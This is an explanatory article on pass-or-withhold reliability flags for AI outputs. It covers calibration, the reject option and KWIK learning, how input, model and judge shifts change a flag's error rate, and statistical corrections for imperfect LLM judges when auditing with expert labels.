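# Reliability flags for AI outputs: building them, calibrating them and keeping them valid when the system changes

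## What a reliability flag is and how a shift changes its meaning

A reliability flag is a pass-or-withhold label on one output of an AI system. An overseer, the person or organisation that decides what happens to the outputs, uses it to decide whether to rely on that output without checking it. The label is needed because, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, machine-learning models return an answer to every input, including inputs on which they are likely to be wrong.

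Developers train the flag on past outputs that somebody has checked for correctness. The flag therefore relies on the relation between some signal and correctness in those outputs, and it goes wrong when that relation no longer holds for new ones. This can happen without any change to the flag's software.

### The terms, on one example

Suppose an assistant gives 12,000 answers a week, of which 10,800 (90%) are correct and 1,200 are wrong. The overseer is willing to use answers unchecked if at most 2% of the unchecked answers are wrong.

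Each answer has a true label, the best available verdict on whether it was correct. Overseers get true labels through an audit, in which they draw a random sample of answers with known selection probabilities and check each one. When an audit would cost too much, they use a judge instead, which may be a person or another model and can be mistaken.

The system also computes a reliability score from 0 to 1 for every answer. The overseer sets a threshold. Answers that score at or above it pass, and the rest go to a person or are discarded. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) define a selective classifier the same way, as a classifier with a confidence score and a threshold below which it abstains.

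Suppose that the flag passes 90% of the correct answers and 15% of the wrong ones. In a week it passes 9,720 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, or 9,900 of 12,000 outputs, which is a pass rate of 82.5%. The error rate among passed outputs is 180 out of 9,900, or 1.8%, which is within the 2% limit. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the pass rate coverage and the error rate among passed outputs selective risk. Both terms are common in the literature. The limit applies to the average over all passed answers, so some of them may be much riskier.

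Calibration and discrimination are properties of the score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are correct, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A score can have either property without the other. If 90% of a system's answers were correct and it gave every answer a score of 0.9, the score would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Halving every score in a calibrated system would ruin the calibration without changing the ranking.

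Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by score, finds the gap between average score and observed accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose 9,000 answers have an average score of 0.95 and are 93% correct, while another 3,000 have an average score of 0.75 and are 81% correct. The gaps are 2 and 6 percentage points, so the ECE is 3 points. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It gets worse with poor ranking as well as poor calibration. If all 12,000 answers were scored 0.9, which is their overall accuracy, the ECE would be zero but the Brier score would be 0.09, compared with 0 for perfect scoring.

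Rabanser and Papernot compare selective classifiers with an ideal that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. In the example, a flag that ranked answers this way would let the overseer pass all 10,800 correct answers with no errors, or about 11,020 answers at the 2% limit, while the actual flag passes 9,900.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest form of a reliability flag is the reject option in pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rule for rejecting inputs and relates the probability of an error to the probability of a rejection. Suppose a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of *c*. The system should decide whenever its probability of being wrong is below *c*, and reject otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives this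 rule for two classes: choose "positive" if its probability is above 1 − *c*, choose "negative" if that probability is below *c*, and reject in between. With *c* = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. A flag can therefore work without an accurate score for every answer, as long as each score falls on the correct side of the threshold.

The same rule now appears in work on language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a confidence target *t* in their instructions, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At *t* = 0.9 a mistake loses 9 points, so a guess with a 90% chance of being right has an expected score of 0, the same as "I don't know". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scale, on which answering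 has an expected score of *p* minus the threshold, where *p* is the model's probability of being right. The paper cautions that the rule creates an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows *p*. Chow's rule has the same gap, because it turns a probability into a decision but assumes the probability is already known.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for rejection. In ambiguity rejection, the model has not captured the relation between input and answer in some region, perhaps because the input lacks the necessary information. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike anything in the training data, which can happen when inputs drift over time. A rejector that uses only the input will typically detect only novelty. The flag in the running example also uses the assistant's answer, so it can respond to ambiguity too, but its quality then depends on the quality of its confidence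 measure.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a much stricter task, called KWIK learning. A learner receives inputs one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each input, the learner must either give a prediction within a small distance ε of the truth or output "I don't know", after which it observes the answer. One inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure may not exceed a small δ. The number of "I don't know" outputs must also be bounded, ideally by a polynomial. The guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, so a change in the mix of questions could not break it, whereas such a change can make an ordinary reliability flag invalid.

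*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) connects KWIK learning with the reject option. If the learner received the true label at every round, KWIK learning would be a special case of learning with abstention, with an infinite loss for an error and a finite loss for an abstention.

### Why the stricter guarantee is hard to get

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with a group of regulars. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner keeps every pair that fits the evenings observed so far. If all remaining pairs imply the same outcome, it predicts that outcome. If they imply different outcomes, it outputs "I don't know", observes whether a fight breaks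 out and rules out at least one pair. After at most 89 such outputs, only one pair is left. A learner that memorised the outcome for each guest list could output "I don't know" 1,024 times.

This works because the list of hypotheses is short. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give an example in which a long list makes it impractical. Suppose that exactly one string of *n* bits is positive and all the others are negative. A learner allowed one mistake can answer "negative" until it errs, which identifies the positive string. A KWIK learner may not make mistakes, so it must output "I don't know" whenever a string it has not yet seen might be the positive one. In the worst case it does this 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is more than a million for strings of 20 bits. Li and colleagues report a similar problem with simple logical rules, where learning a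 conjunction of *n* yes-or-no variables may require on the order of 2 to the power *n*/2 "I don't know" outputs.

Allowing a learner a few mistakes can greatly reduce how often it has to say "I don't know". Sayedi and colleagues prove that a learner that may make *k* mistakes needs at most (*k* + 1)|*H*|^(1/(*k*+1)) "I don't know" outputs for a class of |*H*| hypotheses. For a million hypotheses, the bound is 999,999 with no mistakes, 2,000 with one and 300 with two. The general algorithm has to go through all the hypotheses, so it is slow for large classes.

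Noise increases the number of "I don't know" outputs. For learning a single unknown probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the bound from Li and colleagues is about 18,400 such outputs. The framework also assumes that the true function is in the class the learner considers. If it isn't, the definition no longer requires accurate outputs, and Li and colleagues leave adapting the framework to that case as an open problem. Nobody has a short list of hypotheses that is sure to contain the function "this language model's answer is correct". Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an article on AI alignment, treats predictors that can indicate their own unreliability as an important goal, but says that KWIK-learnability is hard to show for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

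A practical flag settles for less. It tolerates some errors, on average, among outputs that resemble the ones on which its developers tuned it.

### Input shift, model shift and checker shift

Input shift is a change in the questions or tasks that the system receives. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank that sends a customer's message to a human whenever its routing model is less than 90% confident. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are complaints. The model and the threshold are the same, and complaints and other messages each look as they did before. Statisticians call a change in the class frequencies *p*(*y*) prevalence shift or label shift when *p*(*x* | *y*), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays fixed. Other input shifts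 bring new wording, new topics or a new language.

Model shift is a change in the system itself. A language model's reliability can shift after an update or even a move to a new machine, according to *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026). Iqbal and colleagues compared Nimble-9B, an open model for choosing among fixed options, with its base model, Qwen3.5-9B. The two differ only by an adapter, a small set of extra weights from further training. Nimble-9B was better calibrated than the base model on two collections of customer requests. On financial sentiment it was worse calibrated and scored 12 points lower on Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight. An overseer who had checked only the customer requests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the financial texts.

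Checker shift is a change in the judge or in the standard of correctness. Suppose the overseer replaces the judge, and the new one marks 2% of correct answers as wrong. Of the 9,720 correct answers that pass, it rejects about 194. Adding these to the 180 real errors raises the measured error rate among passed outputs to 3.8%, although neither the assistant nor the flag has changed. The rarer the thing the judge looks for, the larger the share of its detections that are false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a policy that 0.1% of items violate. If a labeller finds 90% of the violations and wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless items, about half of the items it marks are false detections.

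A drifting checker can be hard to detect from inside the system. *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that receive systematically misleading feedback for a time, when a misleading example may look just like a rare but truthful one. In the paper's classification experiments, accuracy recovered afterwards, but the early misleading data still affected the learner's internal dynamics.

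### What a fixed flag means at different accuracies

A flag's meaning can change when the assistant's accuracy changes, even if the flag still passes the same share of correct answers (say, 90%) and of wrong ones (say, 15%).

| Accuracy of the assistant | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Pass rate | Error among passed outputs | Share of withheld answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
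| 98% | 10,584 | 36 | 88.5% | 0.3% | 85% |
| 90% | 9,720 | 180 | 82.5% | 1.8% | 51% |
| 60% | 6,480 | 720 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 15% |

At 60% accuracy, one passed answer in ten is wrong, five times the limit. Among all answers, the odds of wrong to right are (1 − *a*)/*a*, where *a* is the accuracy. The flag multiplies these odds by 0.15/0.90, or one sixth, at every accuracy, so a larger share of passed answers is wrong when accuracy is lower. At 90% accuracy, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:54, which means 1.8% of passed answers are wrong. At 60%, they go from 2:3 to 1:9, which means 10% are wrong.

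By the same formula, the flag breaks the 2% limit if accuracy falls below 89.1%. That is a drop of less than one percentage point, or about 109 more wrong answers in a week of 12,000, so an overseer would be wrong to read "1.8%, limit 2%" as comfortable.

Improvement causes a different problem. At 98% accuracy, the passed answers have a lower error rate than before, but the flag withholds 1,380 answers, of which 1,176 are correct. A person who checks them will find nearly six good answers for every bad one and may well stop taking the warning seriously. An overseer who discards them unread will not see that they have improved. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* makes a similar point about whole models. If a system rarely uses a model with a low reliability estimate, its operators would not notice if that model got better, so they should keep collecting evidence.

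### When the pass probabilities change as well

The calculation above treats the change as label shift, with "correct" and "wrong" as the two classes. It assumes that the shift changes the number of wrong answers but not the distribution of their scores. In practice, a change in the questions often changes both the accuracy and the pass probabilities.

Some invented numbers for the bank illustrate this. Suppose one customer message in ten is a complaint, and the assistant answers 95% of routine messages and 45% of complaints correctly. Its overall accuracy is then 90%. On routine messages, the flag passes 92% of correct answers and 4% of wrong ones. On complaints, it passes 52% of correct answers and 24% of wrong ones. Over the whole week, it passes 90% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones, the same rates as before.

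After the outage, four messages in ten are complaints, and accuracy falls to 75%. Nothing has changed within either kind of message, but most wrong answers now come from complaints, where the flag is weaker. The overall probability of passing therefore falls from 90% to 82% for correct answers and rises from 15% to 22% for wrong ones. The flag passes 7,416 correct answers and 648 wrong ones, an error of 8.0%. An overseer who put the new accuracy into the simple formula but kept the old pass probabilities would have estimated 5.3%.

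Some evidence suggests that such effects can be small. Iqbal and colleagues resampled five labelled datasets to simulate changes in class frequencies. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a set of options, with a classifier they fine-tuned on each task. In 50 moderate shifts, the excess risk at Jev's confidence threshold grew significantly more than the classifier's on only one dataset, by 2.5 percentage points. Over 2,000 simulated shifts, the average difference was at most one point on any dataset. For the models of this type that they tested, miscalibration that existed before any shift mattered more. However, their simulations kept the text within each class unchanged, and a real outage would probably also bring new kinds of complaint.

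Results for computer code are less encouraging. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tested predictors that estimate, without running a program, whether it is correct, and others that estimate whether a model's own verdict on a program is correct. In a new programming language, the trained predictors of program correctness kept only part of their lead over the model's plain output confidence. None of the predictors for the model's verdicts transferred to a new benchmark. When a flag fails in this way, its two pass probabilities move closer together.

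### Lost calibration and lost discrimination

A flag that has lost its calibration can still rank answers well, but its scores no longer mean what they did. When accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and the pass probabilities stay fixed, only calibration is lost. AUROC does not change, because it compares a random correct answer with a random wrong one and so does not depend on the proportion of the two. But the scores are now far too high. Before the fall, an answer with a score of 0.9 had odds of 9:1 of being correct. The overall odds have dropped from 9:1 to 1.5:1, a factor of six. The odds for an answer with a score of 0.9 drop by the same factor, to 1.5:1, which is a 60% probability of being correct. The odds for every other score are also divided by six, so the order of the scores stays the same.

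In this situation a stricter threshold can bring the error back under the limit, but the flag will pass fewer answers. To keep the error within 2% at 60% accuracy, the flag may pass wrong answers at no more than about 3% of the rate at which it passes correct ones. The old threshold passed them at about 17% of that rate. If the new threshold passed, say, 40% of correct answers and 1.2% of wrong ones, the overseer would meet the limit, and the flag would pass about 24% of all answers.

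When a flag loses its discrimination, correct and wrong answers get similar scores and no threshold separates them. Suppose that after an update the assistant is still 90% accurate, but its wrong answers get the same range of scores as its correct ones, and the flag passes 82.5% of each. It still passes 9,900 answers a week, but 990 of them are wrong, up from 180. A higher threshold would only pass fewer answers with the same 10% error rate. Recalibration does not help either. Rabanser and Papernot find that monotone recalibration, which stretches or compresses the scale of scores, has little effect on a selective classifier's performance because it rarely changes the ranking, so improving the flag requires a score that can rank the answers differently.

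Summary figures do not always show such changes. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, added typing errors to French test questions and removed accents and apostrophes. With the heavier edits, the accuracy of the model Qwen3-14B fell from 78.4% to 77.1%, and its Brier score worsened from 0.314 to 0.323, but its ECE improved slightly, from 6.5% to 6.0%. An overseer who watched only the ECE would have concluded that the model's confidence had become a little more trustworthy. In the imagined update, the pass rate also fails to show the problem, because it stays at 82.5% while errors increase. Somebody has to check a sample of the passed answers against true labels to find the 990 wrong ones.

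## Getting the true labels that the flag is checked against

An overseer needs labels to find the wrong answers among those that pass. The overseer can get them by running the output, waiting to see what happens, or asking an expert or another model. These methods differ in what a label costs, how long it takes and how it tends to be wrong.

### Sources of labels

| Source | Cost of a label | Delay | Main errors |
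|---|---|---|---|
| Executable check, such as running a program | Very low once the check exists | Seconds to minutes | Misses faults outside the cases it covers |
| Later outcome, such as a repeat complaint | Low | Days to years | Other causes affect the outcome; unused answers have none |
| Expert review | High | Hours to weeks | Oversights; experts disagree |
| Model as judge | Low | Seconds | Systematic preferences, for example for long answers |

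Executable checks work best when the task fully defines a correct result. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, trained a small model to write programs in BF, a language with eight commands, that print a given output. They ran 10,000 of its programs, and 3,818 printed the right output. Of these, 1,490 differed from the program in the training data, so a checker that only compared the text would have rejected 39% of the correct programs. These programs take no input, so a single run shows whether each one is correct. Most software accepts many inputs, and its tests cover only some of them.

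Later outcomes can be easy to collect. A bank could count an answer as wrong if the customer has to write again about the same problem, although some customers will give up instead. The main drawback is the delay. If outcomes take eight weeks to arrive, an update that raised the weekly errors among passed answers from 180 to 990 would let through 6,480 extra errors before the first outcomes came in.

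Expert review is usually the closest thing to a true label for open-ended answers, but it is slow. At ten minutes per answer, labeling 750 answers takes 125 hours, and labeling a full week's 12,000 would take 2,000. Experts also make mistakes, and training may make a model's wrong answers more convincing to them.

A model acting as judge is fast enough to check every answer, but its errors are often systematic. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists known biases towards longer answers, more confident answers, answers in a certain position and the judge's own answers. The bias towards confidence matters most here because many flags also use the assistant's confidence, so the judge and the flag may miss the same errors.

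Two model judges can label the same outputs very differently. Ermilova and colleagues had two models label 6,845 solutions to maths problems. A matching judge compared the steps of each solution with a reference solution by a larger model. A step-checking judge looked for the first wrong step and accepted the solution if it found none. The matching judge accepted 94% of the solutions and the step-checking judge 50%. Between the first and second batch of problems, the share accepted rose from 92% to 97% for the matching judge and from 29% to 72% for the step-checking judge. Ermilova and colleagues considered the step-checking judge more reliable because the matching judge accepted almost everything. That is a good reason to distrust the matching judge, but it doesn't show how often the step-checking judge is wrong. To find that out, somebody has to compare a sample of its verdicts with labels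 from people who can do the maths.

### Auditing passed and withheld answers

In many set-ups a person already checks the withheld answers, but those checks can't serve as the audit because they don't cover errors among the passed answers. In the running example, the flag withholds 2,100 answers a week, of which 1,020 are wrong. Suppose a new type of question leads the assistant to give another 180 wrong answers with high confidence, and all of them pass. The error rate among passed answers doubles from 1.8% to 3.6%, but the reviewers still find 1,020 wrong answers out of 2,100. Later outcomes, by contrast, are missing for the withheld answers, because they exist only for answers that somebody used.

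The overseer therefore needs a random sample from each group. For a rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, the usual sample size at 95% confidence is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*². Estimating a 2% error rate to within one percentage point takes 3.84 × 0.0196/0.0001, or about 750 labels.

A sample of 750 with a 2% error rate contains only 15 errors, and a more exact interval for the true rate runs from 1.2% to 3.3%. An audit of this size would catch a rise to 10%, but it can't establish that an error rate of 1.8% is below a limit of 2%. To measure 1.8% to within 0.2 points, the overseer would need about 17,000 labels, more than the number of answers that pass in a week. A sample with no errors can support the claim with far fewer labels. If 150 random passed answers are all correct, the error rate is probably below 2%. At a true rate of 1.8%, however, only about one such sample in 15 would have no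 errors.

To get figures for all outputs, the overseer has to weight each group's results by its share of the output. Suppose an audit finds 14 errors in 750 passed answers (1.9%) and 121 in 250 withheld ones (48.4%). Pooling them gives 135 errors in 1,000 answers, or 13.5%, which is too high because withheld answers make up 25% of the sample but only 17.5% of the output. The weighted figure is 0.825 × 1.9% + 0.175 × 48.4%, or 10.0%, with a margin of about 1.3 points.

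The same labels give the flag's pass probabilities for wrong and correct answers. Each audited passed answer represents 13.2 answers from that week (9,900/750), and each audited withheld answer represents 8.4. By this weighting, about 1,201 of the week's answers were wrong, and 185 of those (15%) passed. Of the correct answers, 90% passed. An overseer may also sample some answers within a group more heavily than others, such as those just above the threshold, as long as every answer has a known, non-zero chance of selection and the weights account for it.

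A random sample can become unrepresentative if some of its answers can't be labelled. When Ermilova and colleagues applied an automated labelling pipeline to medical questions, they obtained usable labels for 5,978 answers by the model MedGemma from a set of 12,369 questions. If the unlabelled answers are harder to assess, they are probably also more often wrong, and an audit that drops them will underestimate the assistant's error rate. The overseer should count the unlabelled answers and calculate the error rate twice, once excluding them and once assuming they are all wrong.

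### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A model judge can cover all 12,000 answers, but the share that it accepts is not the assistant's accuracy. The difference depends on two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is *θ*, then

reported share = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity).

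The first term covers correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second covers wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. Solving for *θ* gives

true accuracy = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect medical screening test.

If a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 accepts 78% of the answers, the true accuracy is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.48/0.6, or 80%. The raw figure is only two points too low, but it would be ten points too high if accuracy fell to 50%. The judge would then accept 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%, so a fall of 30 points would look like a fall of 18. The divisor in the correction, here 0.6, is the factor by which the judge shrinks every change in accuracy. It is called Youden's *J*, and it is 1 for a perfect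 judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

The correction recovers the 50% as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Suppose specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5, perhaps because the assistant's wrong answers have become more plausible, while true accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The judge still accepts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% of answers. An overseer who corrects this with the old specificity will get 80%, as before, so both the raw and corrected figures stay the same despite the drop in accuracy.

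The method is also fragile when errors are rare, as they are among passed answers. If 98.2% of the passed answers are correct, the same judge accepts 88.9% of all passed answers. Nearly all of its rejections are false alarms, which the correction has to subtract. If the judge's true sensitivity is 0.90 but the overseer uses 0.89, the estimated error rate among passed answers is 0.1% instead of 1.8%. With 0.91, it is 3.4%. The overseer would need about 3,500 correct answers with expert labels to know the sensitivity to within one point, while about 750 labels would measure the error rate directly with the same margin.

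### How uncertain the corrected figure is

In practice an overseer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of outputs with both an expert's label and the judge's verdict. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Write *r* for the reported share, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity, with *n* judged answers and a calibration set of *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ wrong ones. The variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

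[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)².

The three terms reflect the limited number of judged answers, the uncertainty in specificity and the uncertainty in sensitivity. The interval also includes small-sample adjustments, such as adding one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate *s* and *c*.

In the example with 80% accuracy, suppose the judge has checked 12,000 answers and the calibration set contains 100 correct and 100 wrong ones. Without the small-sample adjustments, the margin is ±8.5 percentage points. Sampling error in the judged answers accounts for only 2% of the variance, so having the judge check more would barely reduce the margin.

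Choosing the right mix of correct and wrong answers for the calibration set narrows the interval a little. Lee and colleagues show that, for an accurate judge, the interval is shortest when *m*₀ is about (1/*r* − 1) × √*κ* × *m*₁, where *κ* is the judge's error rate on wrong answers divided by its error rate on correct ones. In the example, using about 134 correct answers and 66 wrong ones reduces the margin from 8.5 to 7.8 points. They first estimate *κ* from a small pilot set, for example ten answers of each type. However, nobody knows which answers are wrong before checking them. An overseer can find wrong answers quickly among the withheld ones, about half of which are wrong, but the judge may be better at spotting those than at spotting the wrong answers that pass.

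Lee and colleagues tested the corrected interval on simulated data at 21 levels of accuracy, with 1,000 judged answers, 200 calibration labels and 10,000 repetitions at each level. It contained the true value about 95% of the time at every level. An interval around the raw share almost never did, except at a few levels where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Lee and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, to estimate how often each of six models wins. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge and 10% of the votes as calibration labels, the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide for many decisions.

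A judge is not always worth using when expert labels are available. Two hundred expert labels on a random sample would measure an accuracy of 80% to within 5.5 points, a smaller margin of error than the corrected judge gives with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the corrected judge gives a smaller variance than expert labels alone, assuming it can check an unlimited number of answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 85% for it to have any advantage. By the same formula, they must exceed about 93% when the assistant's accuracy is 90%, and about 98% when its accuracy is 98%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

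### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a more efficient way to combine a judge with expert labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as using predictions on a large unlabelled sample to make estimates from a small labelled sample more precise. To estimate accuracy, the method takes the share of answers that the judge accepts and subtracts the average difference between judge and expert in the labelled sample. If the judge accepts 78% of all answers, but accepts two percentage points fewer than the expert in the labelled sample, the estimate is 80%. The method does not require separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

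A refinement called PPI++ starts from the expert labels and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

estimate = expert accuracy in the sample + *λ* × (judge's share among unlabelled answers − judge's share in the sample).

If the sample has unusually easy answers, the judge will probably accept more of them than usual, and the adjustment lowers the estimate. The weight *λ* is larger when the judge's verdicts are more closely related to the expert's. If they are unrelated, *λ* approaches zero and the estimate relies on the expert labels alone.

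Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, with large samples and without a shift between the labelled and unlabelled answers, prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best *λ* is better still. Applied to the example with 80% accuracy and 200 randomly chosen expert labels, their formulas give these margins:

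| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±7.9 points |
| Expert labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.5 points |

The difference can be much larger for weaker judges. On Chatbot Arena votes, Chen and colleagues used 10% of the data as labels, fewer than 50 votes for each pair of models. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for the Rogan–Gladen correction, which makes the correction almost useless at that sample size.

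Even with PPI++, a mediocre judge helps little when errors are rare. For passed answers with 1.8% errors and the judge from the example, 750 expert labels would be as informative as about 800 without the judge. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.9, they would be as informative as about 1,500. Arawjo suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worthwhile if its squared correlation with the human labels is at least about 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. For the example judge, this figure is 0.34 at 80% accuracy but only 0.06 among the passed answers. Arawjo's software does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. This minimum is far too low for a flag, since about three out of four samples of 15 passed answers would contain no errors.

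### Which method survives a shift

The ranking of the two methods can reverse when the labels are old. Suppose the overseer collected the labels when accuracy was 80% and the judge accepted 78% of outputs. Prediction-powered inference then adds two points to the judge's acceptance rate. If accuracy later falls to 50% and the judge accepts 60%, prediction-powered inference gives an estimate of 62%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct figure of 50%.

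Prediction-powered inference is biased when the calibration set and the judged answers have different proportions of correct answers, because the average difference between judge and expert depends on that proportion. When many answers are correct, the judge's false rejections roughly balance its false acceptances, but when more are wrong, false acceptances outnumber false rejections. Sensitivity and specificity describe the judge's behaviour on correct and wrong answers separately, so a change in the proportion does not affect them. Lee and colleagues simulated this case by keeping the accuracy of the judged answers at 50% and varying the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased.

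Prediction-powered inference does not have this problem when the labels are fresh, because a random sample of the current week's answers reflects the current mix and the judge's current behaviour. For example, if specificity slips to 0.5 and accuracy to 70%, the new labels show that the judge's acceptance rate is eight points too high, and correcting for this gives the right estimate of 70%. An overseer who can regularly label random samples should therefore use PPI++, and keep the Rogan–Gladen correction for periods when only old labels are available. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, most work on prediction-powered inference assumes a sampling scheme that is fixed in advance. An overseer who chooses the next answers to audit based on earlier results needs one of the newer versions that allow for this.

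### When the judge's error rates change

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the answers being evaluated. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both. They also acknowledge that it can fail if answer length, style or prompt type affects the judge differently in the two sets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used 164 labelled pairs of items to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether two items were similar. It lists the assumption of constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs as a limitation.

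*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) provides good evidence that the assumption can fail badly. It used model judges to compare Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as judge, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, mainly because the judge accepted so many of Gemma's wrong answers. The raw verdicts put Gemma 13 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using one calibration set for both models, increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with an interval from 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval did not include the true difference.

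An assistant before and after an update is like these two models, so an overseer should not assume that old estimates of the judge's error rates still apply. Checking them helps but doesn't guarantee an accurate correction. On maths questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in *J* between the two models, yet the shared correction with the same judge put Gemma behind by 9 points when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* with confidence intervals, stating where the calibration labels came from, and making weaker claims when *J* is low or unstable.

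The judge's error rates can also differ between passed and withheld answers in the same week. Suppose the judge detects 840 of the 1,200 wrong answers, a specificity of 0.7. If it tends to accept confident answers, it might detect 786 of the 1,020 withheld errors but only 54 of the 180 that pass. Its specificity among passed answers is then 0.3. An overseer who applied the overall figure of 0.7 to the passed answers would estimate that 0.6% of them are wrong, when 1.8% are. For factors such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates within each group and then combining the results. The same remedy applies here, but it needs many labels, because 750 audited passed answers contain only about 14 errors, far too few for a precise estimate of specificity.

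A judge's labels still need correction when the judge agrees closely with experts. A judge that accepted every passed answer would agree with the experts 98.2% of the time but find no errors. In simulations, Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, false positives (statistically significant results where no real difference exists) were most likely when agreement was "almost perfect".

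### When experts disagree or the standard changes

All these corrections treat the expert's label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that experts either agree or settle their differences by a rule fixed in advance. They suggest that if experts disagree systematically, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgements. Disagreement between people also makes it hard to assess a model used as a judge. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers in 68.34% of cases. The model was presumably wrong in some of the remaining cases, but in others a second person might also have disagreed with the first.

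With a 2% error limit, the rule for settling disagreements between experts can determine whether the flag passes its audit. Suppose three experts review 750 passed answers. All three reject 6 answers, exactly two reject another 9, and exactly one rejects another 30. By majority vote, 15 answers are wrong, or 2.0%, just within the limit. The error rate is 0.8% if an answer counts as wrong only when all three reject it, and 6.0% if one rejection is enough. The overseer should choose the rule before seeing the results, based on how much harm an error would do. One expert's objection may be enough to withhold an answer about drug doses, while a majority seems reasonable for the tone of a letter.

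Sending a second expert only the answers that the first expert rejected saves money but biases the result. The second expert can overturn wrong rejections but never sees the errors that the first one missed, so the second review can only lower the estimated error rate. A random sample of the accepted answers should go to the second expert too.

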